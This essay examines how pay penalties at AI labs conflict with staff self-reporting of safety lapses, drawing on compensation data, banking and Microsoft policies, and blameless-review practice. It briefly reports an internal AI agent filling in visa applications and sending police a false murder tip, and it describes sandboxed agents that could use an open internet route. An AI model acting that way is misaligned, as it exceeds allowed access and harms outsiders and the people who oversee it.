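# Pay penalties for safety lapses and the protection of self-reporting at AI labs

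## How pay penalties and self-reporting come into conflict

A pay penalty is any loss of bonus, deferred pay or equity that an employer imposes on someone because of that person's conduct. A self-report is a person's report of a lapse in which they took part. Employers in hazardous industries want staff to take care, and the threat of losing money is one way to encourage that. They also want to hear about mistakes early, and the person who made a mistake is often the first to know of it and sometimes the only one. These two aims conflict especially sharply at AI labs, the companies that build and test the most capable AI systems, because staff hold very large amounts of company stock and a single wrong setting can let an AI system act where its makers never meant it to.

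### A test with an open connection

Suppose an engineer at such a lab sets up a test of an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps by running programs and using other software, with little supervision. The test should run in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no route to the internet, but the engineer leaves a route open. The agent runs overnight, finishes its task and does nothing harmful. In the morning the engineer notices the open route, closes it and realises that nobody else has seen it.

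The lab would benefit a good deal from hearing about this. An agent with internet access could have looked up answers or fetched tools, so the safety team may be misreading the test score. The belief that nothing harmful happened rests on one person's reading of the logs, and a colleague with more time might read them differently. Engineers also copy one another's set-ups. If the open route came from a shared template, other tests have it too, and the next agent to run in one of them may be more capable or worse behaved. Once the lab knows, it can repair the template or add an automatic check that refuses to start a test while a route is open. This requires only a short investigation, and there is no victim to compensate.

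The engineer's position is much less comfortable. If she reports the open route, she may earn some thanks, but she risks her bonus, her unvested stock, her standing with the manager who decides on promotions and possibly her job. If she stays silent, she loses nothing unless someone else later finds it, so her choice depends on the probability of discovery. A report mainly benefits the lab, her colleagues and people outside it, while she alone bears the risk.

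The prospect of losing stock affects an employee both before and after a safety lapse. On the evening before a test, it gives her a reason to check the settings again. By the next morning, she can't undo the lapse, and the same prospect gives her a reason not to report it. A larger penalty strengthens both reasons.

The same tension arises in larger reporting systems. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They observe that few systems serve both learning from failures and holding someone to account for them, because the two purposes tend to require opposite designs. For example, if companies report voluntarily to a regulator that can also fine them, the prospect of fines would deter reports. This argument rests on reasoning about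 incentives and on earlier literature, and the paper does not measure how many reports a fine deters. It also mostly concerns reports made outside the company. An engineer reporting to her own employer has a similar incentive to stay silent, but the employer knows far more about her work than a regulator knows about a company, and it controls her income.

### Lapses, incidents and near misses

The engineer committed a lapse, which is a human act or omission that breaks or weakens a safety measure, whether or not harm follows. An incident is an event in which a safety measure failed and harm, or unauthorised action by an AI system, followed. If the agent had used the open route to break into a stranger's server, the lab would have had an incident. Instead, it had a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim count near misses as a kind of incident, and note that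 there was no agreed definition of an AI incident in July 2025. The narrower definition above helps when discussing punishment because it separates what a person did from what resulted.

The engineer's lapse is the same in both versions of the story. Only the agent's behaviour differs, and she did not control that. A lab that scales its penalties to the harm done will therefore punish bad luck to some extent. Scaling them to the lapse avoids this, but the lab then has to penalise near misses too, which are the cases where it depends most on people coming forward. The owner of a server may complain after a break-in, but if a connection was left open overnight and nothing happened, the engineer may be the only person who could report it.

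### Malus, clawback and forfeiture

Labs pay their staff partly in equity, usually as stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, or as restricted stock units, which are promises of shares once the employee has met certain conditions. The most common condition is staying at the company, and the award vests, or becomes the employee's, in instalments over that time. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives an example from the share prospectus of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options when he joined in 2024. A quarter vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the following three years. At the end of 2025, he could exercise about 5.8 million of them and could not yet exercise the other 8.2 million or so.

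An employer can take equity away in several ways, depending on whether it has vested. Malus means cancelling or reducing pay that the employer has awarded but that has not yet vested or reached the employee. Clawback means taking back pay that has already vested or been paid. Forfeiture means losing unvested equity on leaving, and under ordinary vesting terms it happens without any finding of fault. An engineer who resigns to join a rival forfeits her unvested stock, and nobody would call that a punishment. But if the lab dismisses her over the open connection, she loses the same stock because of her conduct, which is in effect a pay penalty. A lab can therefore impose a very large pay penalty even if none of its contracts has a malus clause. It can also pay her a smaller bonus that year, which outsiders may find hard to distinguish from an ordinary judgement of performance.

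Suppose the engineer has a $4 million stock grant that vests evenly over four years, and she is two years in. Malus can reach the unvested $2 million, as can forfeiture if she leaves. Only clawback can reach the other $2 million, and it is harder to use. Under malus the employer withholds shares, but under clawback it has to recover money from someone who may have sold the shares, paid tax on the proceeds and bought a house. Employees can sometimes sell quickly. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*, when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and up to another 35% after the company's results for the year.

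Faster vesting leaves less pay subject to malus. OpenAI has dropped its rule that new staff work for six months before any equity vests, as Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. It did so to compete for staff. New hires now own some stock outright sooner, and a lab that wanted that stock back after a lapse would need a clawback.

### How much an employee could lose

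OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of about $1.5 million each in stock-based pay in 2025, according to Fore (2026) in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Jacobs adds that, by the Journal's comparison, this was about 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies before they went public. The $4 million grant in the example is also plausible. Fore cites Tim Tully, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, who puts stock grants for research scientists at a well-advanced start-up at $2 million to $4 million.

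The $1.5 million figure needs some caution because, as Quartz points out, it comes from financial projections that OpenAI shared with investors, and OpenAI declined to comment on it. It is also a mean, which a few very large packages can pull well above what a typical engineer receives. Accounts filed in Britain lend it some support. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 at a total cost of £258 million, or about £2.3 million each. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney, in *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026), splits the total into about £87 million in wages and about £168 million in share awards, or roughly £1.5 million in shares per person. One small office may not resemble the whole company, but the British figure is of the same order of magnitude as the $1.5 million.

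At Anthropic the sums are larger still, because they cover everything staff have accumulated rather than one year's pay. The company sold its shares at $83 each, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At $83, the shares underlying staff options and stock units were worth $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million for each of 5,300 employees, as calculated in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old*. That average ignores the price staff must pay to exercise their options, which is small at $2.91 a share, and it counts any options former employees still hold as belonging to current ones.

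For pay penalties, the unvested part of employees' equity matters more than the total. Anthropic's stock units covered 1.03 billion shares, worth about $85 billion at the offer price. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that on the day of the listing these units had not yet met their service condition, which takes four years to satisfy for most such awards. Option holders had a further $119 billion in paper gains at the end of September, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to International Business Times Australia. That leaves about $46 billion in option gains and $85 billion in stock units unvested. The two figures use slightly different share prices, but together they come to about $25 million per employee that malus or forfeiture could in principle reach. This total measures exposure and doesn't show how often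 a lab takes equity away, or for what.

When employees hold this much equity, cancelling it is a poorly calibrated penalty, because the amount lost depends on the share price and not on how serious the lapse was. According to Financial Express, an Anthropic share was worth $17.66 at the end of 2025. If the company had cancelled 10,000 of an engineer's units then, she would have lost about $177,000 at that price, or $830,000 at the offer price eleven months later. The penalty also hurts some employees more than others. An early employee whose options vested long ago could lose every unvested share and remain rich, while a recent hire who made the same mistake in the same job might lose nearly everything the job had promised her. If fear of loss keeps people quiet, it probably affects newcomers most, and they may also be the most likely to get a setting wrong.

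### Self-reports and whistleblowing

Self-reporting and whistleblowing need different protection, though people often discuss them together. A whistleblower usually discloses the conduct of other people or of the company itself, often to a regulator or the press. The engineer would disclose her own conduct to her employer, through whatever channel the lab provides. Wei and Heim likewise leave whistleblowing out of their study of incident reporting.

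A whistleblower mainly needs protection against retaliation, meaning punishment for speaking up. A rule against retaliation protects the engineer less than it seems to, because her employer can sincerely say that it is grateful for the report and is penalising her only for the lapse. She needs limited immunity, a promise not to punish the lapse she reports, subject to stated conditions and exclusions. Whistleblowing and self-reporting can overlap. If she left the route open because her manager told her to skip the check, her message is both a self-report and a complaint about her manager.

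Leaving the engineer's name off the report gives her only limited protection. Wei and Heim classify reporting systems as open, confidential or anonymous, depending on who learns the reporter's identity. In a confidential system only the recipient learns it, and in an anonymous one nobody does. In a large hospital or airline, an anonymous account of a mistake may point to any of hundreds of people. But this engineer set up the test herself, so any description precise enough to be useful would identify her to her team.

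### Three views and what divides them

Under a "just culture", an organisation punishes gross negligence and wilful violations but not honest mistakes. This is the best-known attempt to maintain discipline without discouraging candour, and much of the disagreement over pay penalties is about whether it can work.

One view is that a lab should dock pay after serious lapses, because people take more care when their own money is at stake. The opposite view is that a lab should keep penalties away from incident reporting altogether, because it needs to hear about errors more than it needs to punish them. A third view is that penalties should depend on fault, so that the lab protects honest mistakes and penalises recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

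People who hold these views may well want the same things. They differ over four questions, and those are largely questions of fact:

1. Do penalties suppress reports? The engineer has a motive to keep quiet, but people also report out of duty, habit or loyalty to colleagues, and it takes evidence to show how far a threat to pay overrides such motives.
2. Would the lab find out anyway? If automatic monitoring catches nearly every open connection, the engineer gains little by silence and the lab loses little by punishing her. Someone who believes this can favour penalties while conceding that they discourage reports.
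3. Can anyone judge fault fairly? The engineer may have forgotten the setting, left it open to save an hour, or known the danger and not cared, and the same line in a configuration file is consistent with each. The case for drawing a line by fault needs an investigator who can tell these apart, and staff who trust that investigator to do so.
4. Would staff believe a promise of protection? The engineer acts on what she expects to happen to her, whatever the policy document promises. With several million dollars of unvested stock in the balance, a modest doubt about whether the lab will keep its word may be enough to decide the matter.

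## The case for taking pay away after serious lapses

The case for pay penalties begins with the fact that a lapse can harm other people far more than it harms the person responsible. An engineer who skips a check on the network settings saves an hour. If the agent she is testing then breaks into a stranger's server, the stranger suffers most of the damage and her employer some of it, while she loses little unless her employer penalizes her. The prospect of having part of her pay taken back gives her a personal reason to do the check.

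### Why ordinary incentives may fall short

AI labs grant equity so that staff share in the company's success, which depends heavily on keeping up with rivals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus as claiming that the business will lose to its competitors unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Stock in such a company would lose much of its value if work stopped, as a commenter on the forum post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* points out. The commenter recommends paying staff mainly in money that would keep its value through a halt.

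This part of the argument is weaker than it looks for any one engineer. She is one of several thousand employees, so finishing a test a day early or causing an incident barely moves the share price. The pressure to hurry probably reaches her through her managers, who decide her next stock grant and can see a finished test much more easily than a setting she checked twice. Formal pay targets elsewhere in business also favour adopting AI. *AI in Incentive Plans*, a review by the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer of about 2,500 public companies' filings in 2026, found only 58 that considered AI in executives' incentives, and most of those rewarded adopting it or building the capacity to use it.

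A lab's serious failure may harm people who have no connection with the lab. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, describes an internal Anthropic agent that tried to fill in American visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither action had much effect, because the visa forms were incomplete and the police treated the tip as spam. But neither the visa authorities nor the police had any say in how carefully Anthropic ran the agent. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports another warning that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large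 for the company to insure.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and their usual remedy is to charge whoever causes it. Strict liability, the legal doctrine that Kahn discusses, would make a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was not negligent. A pay penalty passes part of that charge to the person who decides whether to check the setting. That part can only be small, because even an employee with $25 million in stock could not pay damages that no insurer will cover.

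Dismissal, the usual punishment for serious misconduct, may not frighten people whom rival labs want to hire. According to the forum post, staff at leading labs know they can threaten to leave in large numbers for competitors. If a rival will hire the engineer within a week and replace the stock she forfeits, she loses little by being dismissed. The lab loses a good deal, and because she knows this, she may doubt that it would dismiss her over one open connection. A $100,000 deduction is a more believable threat because the lab can carry it out and still keep her.

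Malus has a similar weakness. Unvested stock gives employees a reason to stay, so each share the lab cancels makes it easier for them to leave. Some staff also have a lot of money that malus cannot take away. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares held by people with at least two years' service, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

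Penalties may also influence colleagues who never incur one. Suppose a lab requires a second person to check the network settings before every test, but engineers who skip this step earn the same bonuses as those who wait for it. The careful engineers finish later and gain nothing, and before long most people will treat the check as optional. For this purpose, a penalty's predictability matters more than its size. A deduction after nearly every serious breach would do more to keep people following the rule than a ruinous one that the lab imposes once in five years.

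### Pay and misconduct in banking

Banks and their regulators have already turned this reasoning into policy. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, set out the general position in its *Supplementary Guidance to the FSB Principles and Standards on Sound Compensation Practices* (2018). It wrote the guidance after traders had manipulated interest-rate benchmarks and currency markets and banks had mis-sold products. The guidance cites an estimate that the 50 largest banks in Europe and the United States had paid more than $320 billion in fines and restitution since the financial crisis.

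The Board says all variable pay, meaning everything above fixed salary, should be at risk when misconduct occurs. At a minimum, it wants firms to cut pay in two situations. One is misconduct that causes significant losses to the firm or its customers. The other is fraud, gross negligence or a material failure of risk controls, including a serious breach of internal rules, "regardless of the scale of the damage". The second rule allows a bank to penalise a near miss. Penalties can also extend to managers who should have known about a problem and did too little about it. The Board recommends some protection for the accused, including a chance to make their case and written reasons for any cut, although a firm may freeze their awards while it investigates.

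Two features of the guidance matter for AI labs. Someone can incur a penalty without causing any harm, but its size depends partly on fines, financial losses and damage to reputation, and so partly on luck. The Board also lists factors that firms should weigh when deciding how far a person is to blame, including rank, intent, recklessness, lack of training and past misconduct, but the list omits whether the person came forward. A bank could add this factor, since the list is a minimum and the guidance is not binding. National regulators can be firmer. The FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, expects the firms it covers to use reduced awards, malus or clawback at least for material misconduct.

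The Board presents this as good practice, and the guidance contains no test of whether pay cuts reduce misconduct. The comparison with AI labs is also imperfect, because traders who rigged benchmarks usually knew what they were doing and expected to profit. The engineer who left the connection open gained an hour at most and may not have meant to do it.

### Microsoft's security bonuses

Microsoft is a closer comparison because its problem was careless engineering. According to TechTarget, a US government review board blamed errors at Microsoft for a breach by Chinese state-sponsored hackers that came to light in July 2023, and called the company's security culture "inadequate". Microsoft's blog post *Security above all else* (May 2024) promised to base part of senior leaders' pay on progress against security plans and milestones. CIO Dive reported that senior leaders would review that progress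 every week and Microsoft's board would review it every quarter.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a congressional committee in June 2024 that, from the new financial year, security would determine one-third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus. In August the company made security a "core priority" that all employees would discuss with their managers in performance reviews. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus, and he received about $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay for the year was still about $79 million, most of it in stock.

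Of these measures, only Nadella's cut resembles a penalty for something that had already gone wrong, and he volunteered for it. The rest reward progress and apply most strongly to executives, who rarely configure servers but decide how much time their engineers have to do it properly. If engineers hurry mainly because of pressure from managers, it makes sense to direct the incentive at executives. This also gives engineers less reason to hide their mistakes than cutting their own pay would. The promise to link pay to security is not evidence that security improved.

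### What AI labs disclose about pay

Anthropic published its executives' pay terms in its S-1 prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026. According to Financial Express, a clawback policy lets the company recover pay if it restates, or corrects, its published accounts. The newspaper's summary includes no clawback or forfeiture for safety lapses.

In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, adopted Rule 10D-1, which requires companies listed in the United States to have a restatement clawback, a policy for recovering bonuses that were based on wrong financial figures. Suppose a company overstates its profit and pays an executive $1 million, when the correct figure would have earned her $700,000. The company must recover the extra $300,000, even if she had nothing to do with the error. A safety lapse doesn't make any published figure wrong, so there is no bonus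 to recalculate. Even if an escaped agent cost a lab a billion dollars, the rule wouldn't apply as long as the lab reported the loss accurately.

The rule would miss most of the relevant people and pay in any case. It covers only executive officers, which excludes the engineer, and only pay that depends on a financial measure such as profit or share price, which excludes time-vested stock. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received a package worth $17.96 million in 2025, including about $13.3 million in stock units and options that Financial Express describes as vesting over time. The stock units also required the company's share registration to take effect, but that isn't a financial measure either.

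Under agreements signed in October 2026, Anthropic would owe Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, 24 months' salary and a further 12 months of vesting each if it dismissed them without cause. At their current salary of $1.38 million, the cash comes to about $2.8 million each. If the board removed one of them over a safety failure, the company would owe this severance unless the failure counted as "cause" under the contract.

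None of this shows whether any AI lab ties forfeiture to safety. Employers seldom publish ordinary staff's stock agreements, and such an agreement could let a lab cancel unvested shares for misconduct in general without mentioning safety. But a clause does little to deter staff who have never noticed it. The Financial Stability Board asks firms to specify in advance what will trigger a pay cut and to explain it to all employees.

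### The price of a confession

The main objection to taking pay away is that people who fear a penalty will hide their lapses, and some research on corporate clawbacks suggests that they do discourage admissions. But Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that an authority can get people to report their own offences, without weakening the incentive to avoid them, by reducing the penalty enough for those who confess. They wrote mainly about law enforcement but noted that employers could treat staff who admit to misconduct in the same way.

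Call the penalty for a lapse that the lab discovers for itself F, and the probability of discovery p. An engineer who stays silent loses F with probability p and nothing otherwise, so her expected loss is p × F. If she reports the lapse, she pays a fixed charge, r. As long as she cares only about the money and is indifferent to risk, she will report whenever

r < p × F.

The lab should set r, the penalty for a lapse the engineer reports herself, slightly below p × F, where p is the chance that an unreported lapse is discovered and F is the penalty if it is. Suppose F is $600,000 and p is 0.1. Staying silent costs her $60,000 on average, so a $55,000 penalty is low enough that she would report the lapse.

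The new scheme deters lapses almost as well as the old one, although at first it seems to give up most of the deterrent. When an employee decides on the evening before the test whether to skip the check, a $600,000 penalty with a one-in-ten chance of discovery gives her an expected loss of $60,000. Under the new scheme she expects to lose $55,000, and the lab now hears about the lapse.

Kaplow and Shavell identify two further benefits. The lab saves the cost of investigating people who have already confessed, and those people face a certain penalty instead of a gamble. Most people would rather lose $60,000 for certain than take a one-in-ten chance of losing $600,000, so the lab could charge a cautious person somewhat more than $60,000 and she would still report.

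A lab could instead keep the full penalty for everyone and add a surcharge for concealment. Reporting would cost $600,000, so it would be the cheaper choice only if the expected cost of silence were higher than that. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the total penalty for a concealed lapse would have to exceed $6 million, including a surcharge of more than $5.4 million. The table shows how both figures change with the probability of discovery.

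| Chance of discovery | Reporter's charge must be below | Extra penalty for concealment if reporters get no discount |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $540,000 | about $67,000 |
| 50% | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| 10% | $60,000 | $5.4 million |
| 1% | $6,000 | $59.4 million |
| 0.1% | $600 | $599.4 million |

A penalty cannot exceed what a person has to lose. The engineer with $2 million in unvested stock could not pay $6 million through malus, so the surcharge would fail at a 10% chance of discovery. The same limit restricts the discount scheme. If the lab can take at most $2 million from her, her expected penalty for staying silent is $200,000, and charging her more than that for reporting would make silence cheaper.

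The right discount also depends on when someone comes forward. Kaplow and Shavell argue that it should be large when investigators have little evidence and small once they have a lot. If the engineer reports the morning after the test, the lab should charge her less than $60,000. If she waits until the security team has begun reading the logs and the chance of discovery has risen to 80%, it can charge her almost $480,000. This rewards early reports, which are also the most useful. Kaplow and Shavell observe that, in practice, discounts often seem too small to persuade people to confess.

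### Where the calculation breaks down

The argument depends on people knowing that they have committed a lapse. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that some do not, such as a company unaware that a chemical it uses is regulated as toxic. An engineer who never notices the open route cannot report it, whatever discount the lab offers. If the lab later finds it, her silence looks the same as concealment. She owes $600,000 for failing to notice the route, while a colleague who left one open on purpose and confessed owes $55,000. With a surcharge for concealment, the honest engineer would owe $6 million.

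Kaplow and Shavell find that self-reporting keeps its advantages even when investigators make mistakes. But the mistakes in their model are about whether a person committed the act. A lab would also need to establish whether the person knew about it, and the logs may not show that.

The calculation also requires both sides to have a reasonable idea of p. Suppose the lab charges reporters $55,000 because it believes it discovers one lapse in ten, but the engineer puts the chance at one in fifty. Silence then costs her an expected $12,000, so she says nothing. She may well be right about the chance, because she knows which logs exist and who reads them. The lab is in a worse position to judge because it doesn't know how many lapses it has missed.

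In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a person commits an offence when its benefit to them exceeds the expected penalty. This fits an engineer who leaves the route open to save an hour. It fits much less well if she forgot to close it, because she wasn't weighing the benefit against the penalty at the time. A penalty could still influence earlier choices, such as whether to use a checklist or to set up a test at midnight. Kaplow and Shavell say their analysis also covers people who take precautions and then report any harm that occurs. But penalizing someone for a slip that careful people also make does little to make anyone more careful.

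The formula also leaves out what an engineer loses by reporting beyond the formal charge. Suppose that once her manager knows about the lapse, she can expect to lose $50,000 in future bonuses and promotions, whether she reports it or the lab finds it. She is certain to lose that money if she reports, but has only a one in ten chance of losing it if she stays silent. Reporting then leaves her better off financially, on average, only if the formal charge for a reported lapse is below $15,000. If she stood to lose more than about $67,000 in bonuses and promotions, reporting would leave her worse off than silence even with no formal charge. Many people may report anyway out of a sense of duty, but a lab can't count on that.

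### Near misses and the vanishing charge

Many near misses leave almost no trace. If only the engineer noticed the open connection, the chance that anyone else will find out may be one in a thousand. The highest charge that would still make reporting the better choice is then $600, which is trivial to someone with millions of dollars in stock. The lab cannot solve this by raising the penalty for concealment, because the total would have to exceed $600 million.

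There is a good argument for dropping even the $600. Kaplow and Shavell point out that because collecting a charge has administrative costs, it may not be worth charging people who report less harmful acts. To collect $600, a lab would have to establish the facts, decide on fault and perhaps hear an appeal. The lab also gains more from a report than the basic model includes. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that early news of a toxic spill can help limit the damage. Early news of a faulty template could likewise prevent the next incident.

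The theory behind pay penalties therefore implies that employees should lose almost no pay for reporting near misses that would otherwise stay hidden. Supporters of penalties can accept this and still want a heavy penalty for a serious lapse that an employee knowingly conceals. They can also try to raise the chance of detecting lapses without a report through automatic monitoring. That would justify larger penalties for employees who report, but only to the extent that the monitoring works in practice.

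A lab can waive the penalty for an engineer's first self-reported lapse with almost no loss of deterrence, because she would have lost almost nothing by staying silent. If every confession were free, she could leave the route open every week and report it each time. But the lab learns from her reports whose tests to check, so it is more likely to discover her next lapse. It can therefore charge her more for reporting that lapse without making her better off staying silent.

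## The case for keeping penalties away from incident reporting

Under the economic argument, a lab would impose almost no penalty on someone who reported a near miss that nobody else had noticed. Some safety researchers would go further and remove penalties from incident reporting altogether, even for serious lapses. Sidney Dekker, a prominent member of this group with experience as a pilot, advised organisations in *Just culture* (2008) to abolish financial and professional penalties after an incident, arguing that penalties make incidents shameful and so lead people to conceal them.

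The argument is that most lapses arise from working conditions, and that the people closest to those conditions know the most about them. They will share what they know only if it is safe to do so. On this view, an organisation that punishes them loses more in knowledge than it gains in extra care.

### Lapses and working conditions

The first premise comes from safety engineering. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2012) rejects the old assumption that operators cause most accidents and that rewards and punishments will greatly reduce them. She holds that operator error is a product of the environment, so an organisation that wants fewer errors has to change the environment. She also argues that "blame is the enemy of safety" and that investigators should ask how the whole system contributed to a loss instead of looking for someone to blame.

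Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in a workbook for engineers, describes an outage that illustrates her point. Engineers were retiring a rack of servers when the automated process wiped the disks and then failed at a later step. They ran it again to find the fault. The list of machines to wipe was now empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as an instruction to wipe everything. Within minutes it had erased every machine of that kind worldwide. Rerunning a failed process is ordinary engineering practice, and fining whoever did it would have left the bug in place.

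Leveson states her lesson as a principle and does not count how many lapses fit it. But even Robert Wachter, a doctor who favours penalties for some unsafe conduct, told a conference that most errors are innocent slips and mistakes, according to the medical news site MDedge.

Personal carelessness and poor conditions can also occur together. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), which applies Leveson's lessons to AI, discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The test driver had been looking at her phone. American accident investigators named her conduct as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of drivers and its lack of safeguards against complacency. Punishing the driver would have left those problems in place for the next one.

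### What silence costs

Staff often know about a hazard long before their managers do. Dekker retells the case of an anaesthetist who reached into a drawer for a drug to reverse a patient's paralysis near the end of an operation. The drawer also held the paralysing drug, in a vial with the same yellow label and cap, and he injected that instead. The patient was not harmed. When he told his colleagues, he learned that they had made the same mistake and knew the danger, but none of them had spoken out. If the hospital had heard about the first near miss, it could have moved one of the vials.

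Fear is only one possible reason for such silence. Dobbe also lists reporting systems that are hard to use and a lack of follow-up. Fear can affect the content of reports as well as their number. John Allspaw, as chief technology officer of the online marketplace Etsy, argued on his blog, Kitchen Soap, that engineers should be able to give a detailed account of their actions and assumptions without fear of punishment. An engineer who expects a reprimand may report an open connection but leave out the detail the lab most needs, that her whole team routinely skips the check.

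Punishment can also deprive an organisation of its automatic records. After a fatal crash in New Zealand in 1995, prosecutors obtained the cockpit voice recording for a manslaughter case against the pilots. According to Dekker, other pilots soon began disabling their recorders.

Pay penalties could make staff more careful and still leave more lapses hidden, if they reduce reporting enough. At a hypothetical lab, staff commit 100 lapses a year and report 60, leaving 40 hidden. After the lab introduces penalties, they commit only 90 lapses but report just 30% of them, leaving 63 hidden. At that reporting rate, lapses would have to fall to about 57 to bring the hidden number back to 40. Whether penalties reduce reporting this much is an empirical question. The comparison also assumes that hidden lapses matter most, which is reasonable only if the lab can usually fix a reported lapse before it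 does harm.

### How a blameless review runs

Software companies put this argument into practice with a post-incident review called the blameless postmortem. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large online services running), explains the procedure. Teams decide in advance which events require a review, such as any loss of data, an outage above a certain threshold or a failure that the monitoring missed. Afterwards they write a shared account of what happened, the damage, the contributing causes and how they will prevent a repeat. They assume that everyone involved meant well and acted correctly on the information they had. Senior engineers check whether the account goes deep enough into the causes, and the team then circulates it widely.

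The workbook compares a bad review of the disk-wiping outage with a good one. The bad one blames a single engineer, refers to "careless ignorance" and recommends making people less error-prone. The good one proposes specific changes to the software, each with an owner, a priority and a tracking number. Google says a similar failure three years later did much less damage because of those changes.

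A blameless review describes the actions that led to a failure, so colleagues can often tell who took them. The protection comes from how those colleagues respond. One Google engineer released a change that took down a critical service for four minutes, and limited the damage by reversing it at once. He described the episode at a company-wide meeting in 2014, and colleagues gave him two small cash bonuses for how he handled it.

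Google credits these reviews with reducing outages, but the chapter gives no figures. Most of the events that trigger a review would also come to light without a confession. The engineer whose agent did nothing harmful overnight, however, will get no review unless she asks for one. *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* describes another Etsy practice that is closer to her case, in which staff email colleagues about their own mistakes to warn others against repeating them.

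Even after a blameless review, a manager may remember the lapse when deciding on bonuses. Dekker therefore recommends that a separate safety department handle incidents, so that incident reviews don't turn into performance reviews.

### Restorative just culture at Mersey Care

Blameless reviews focus on fixing systems. Dekker also promotes a restorative just culture, which focuses more on the people an incident affects. It starts with three questions: who is hurt, what do they need, and who is obliged to meet that need? If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, the patient may need treatment and an honest explanation. The nurse may also need support, because this approach regards staff who cause harm as victims too. The nurse might be responsible for the explanation, and the hospital for treating the patient and storing its drugs more safely.

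Mersey Care, a National Health Service trust with about 8,000 staff that provides community and mental health care around Liverpool, adopted this approach in 2016. *Restorative Just Culture* (Kaur, de Boer and colleagues, 2019) reports that before the change, half of the trust's clinical staff felt inhibited about speaking up when something went wrong. Staff experienced suspension during an investigation as punishment, although the trust regarded it as neutral. Over 18 months, the trust stopped suspending people unless there was evidence of a threat, and it replaced investigations of suspected offenders with conversations among everyone involved. It also removed judgemental language from its policies and expanded support for staff.

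The researchers spent nine days at the trust, interviewed mainly senior staff and compared records from before and after the change. Disciplinary and suspension cases in two operating units fell from 66 to 37. Reports of adverse events rose by between 7% and 18% a year from 2014 to 2017, and requests for counselling rose by about a third. The researchers estimated the financial benefit at about £2.5 million, or roughly 1% of the trust's costs.

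These results are consistent with Dekker's argument but are weak evidence for it. A trust that stops suspending people will record fewer suspensions whether or not its culture improves. The rise in reports is more informative, but the researchers assumed that the true number of incidents stayed about the same. Their count also begins in 2014, before the new approach. They had no similar trust for comparison and did not interview front-line staff directly. Two of the five researchers worked for Mersey Care, and a third was Dekker. NHS England (2021) noted that some parts of the trust had embraced the change more than others.

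The financial estimate is even less reliable. Kaur and colleagues found that costs were about £5 million lower and assumed that the new culture accounted for half of the reduction. Salary costs, adjusted for inflation and acquisitions, fell from £157 million to £143 million in the 2016–17 financial year but rose to £154 million the year after. Because the trust changed suspensions, investigations and staff support together, nobody can tell from these figures what removing pay penalties alone would achieve.

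### Who draws the line

Dekker objects that people draw the line between honest mistakes and punishable conduct afterwards, when they choose how to describe what happened, so nobody can find it by inspecting the act. He gives the example of a surgeon whom prosecutors in New Zealand charged with manslaughter after three patients died. Each way of describing the case leads to a different remedy. The prosecutors saw a crime, but someone else might have seen a surgeon whose skills nobody regularly tested, or a hospital that gave him medical students as assistants instead of junior doctors.

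The usual tests of fault still require this kind of judgement. One is whether a person knowingly broke a procedure, but people routinely adapt written procedures that don't fit the task. Another is whether they took reasonable care, and somebody has to decide what was reasonable, usually after learning the outcome.

Dekker concludes that who decides which errors deserve punishment matters more than how those errors are defined. Under a 2003 European directive, for example, states were not to prosecute people who reported incidents except for gross negligence, but each state's courts decided what counted as gross. A lab that made the same promise to its engineers would also judge the exceptions itself, and it might rather blame an engineer than admit that its procedures were poor.

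In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013), Dekker told Wachter about research in American hospitals in which doctors typically found the outcomes of just-culture procedures fair and nurses found them unfair. He would put people of different ranks on the panel, such as a theatre nurse when the case concerns a surgeon.

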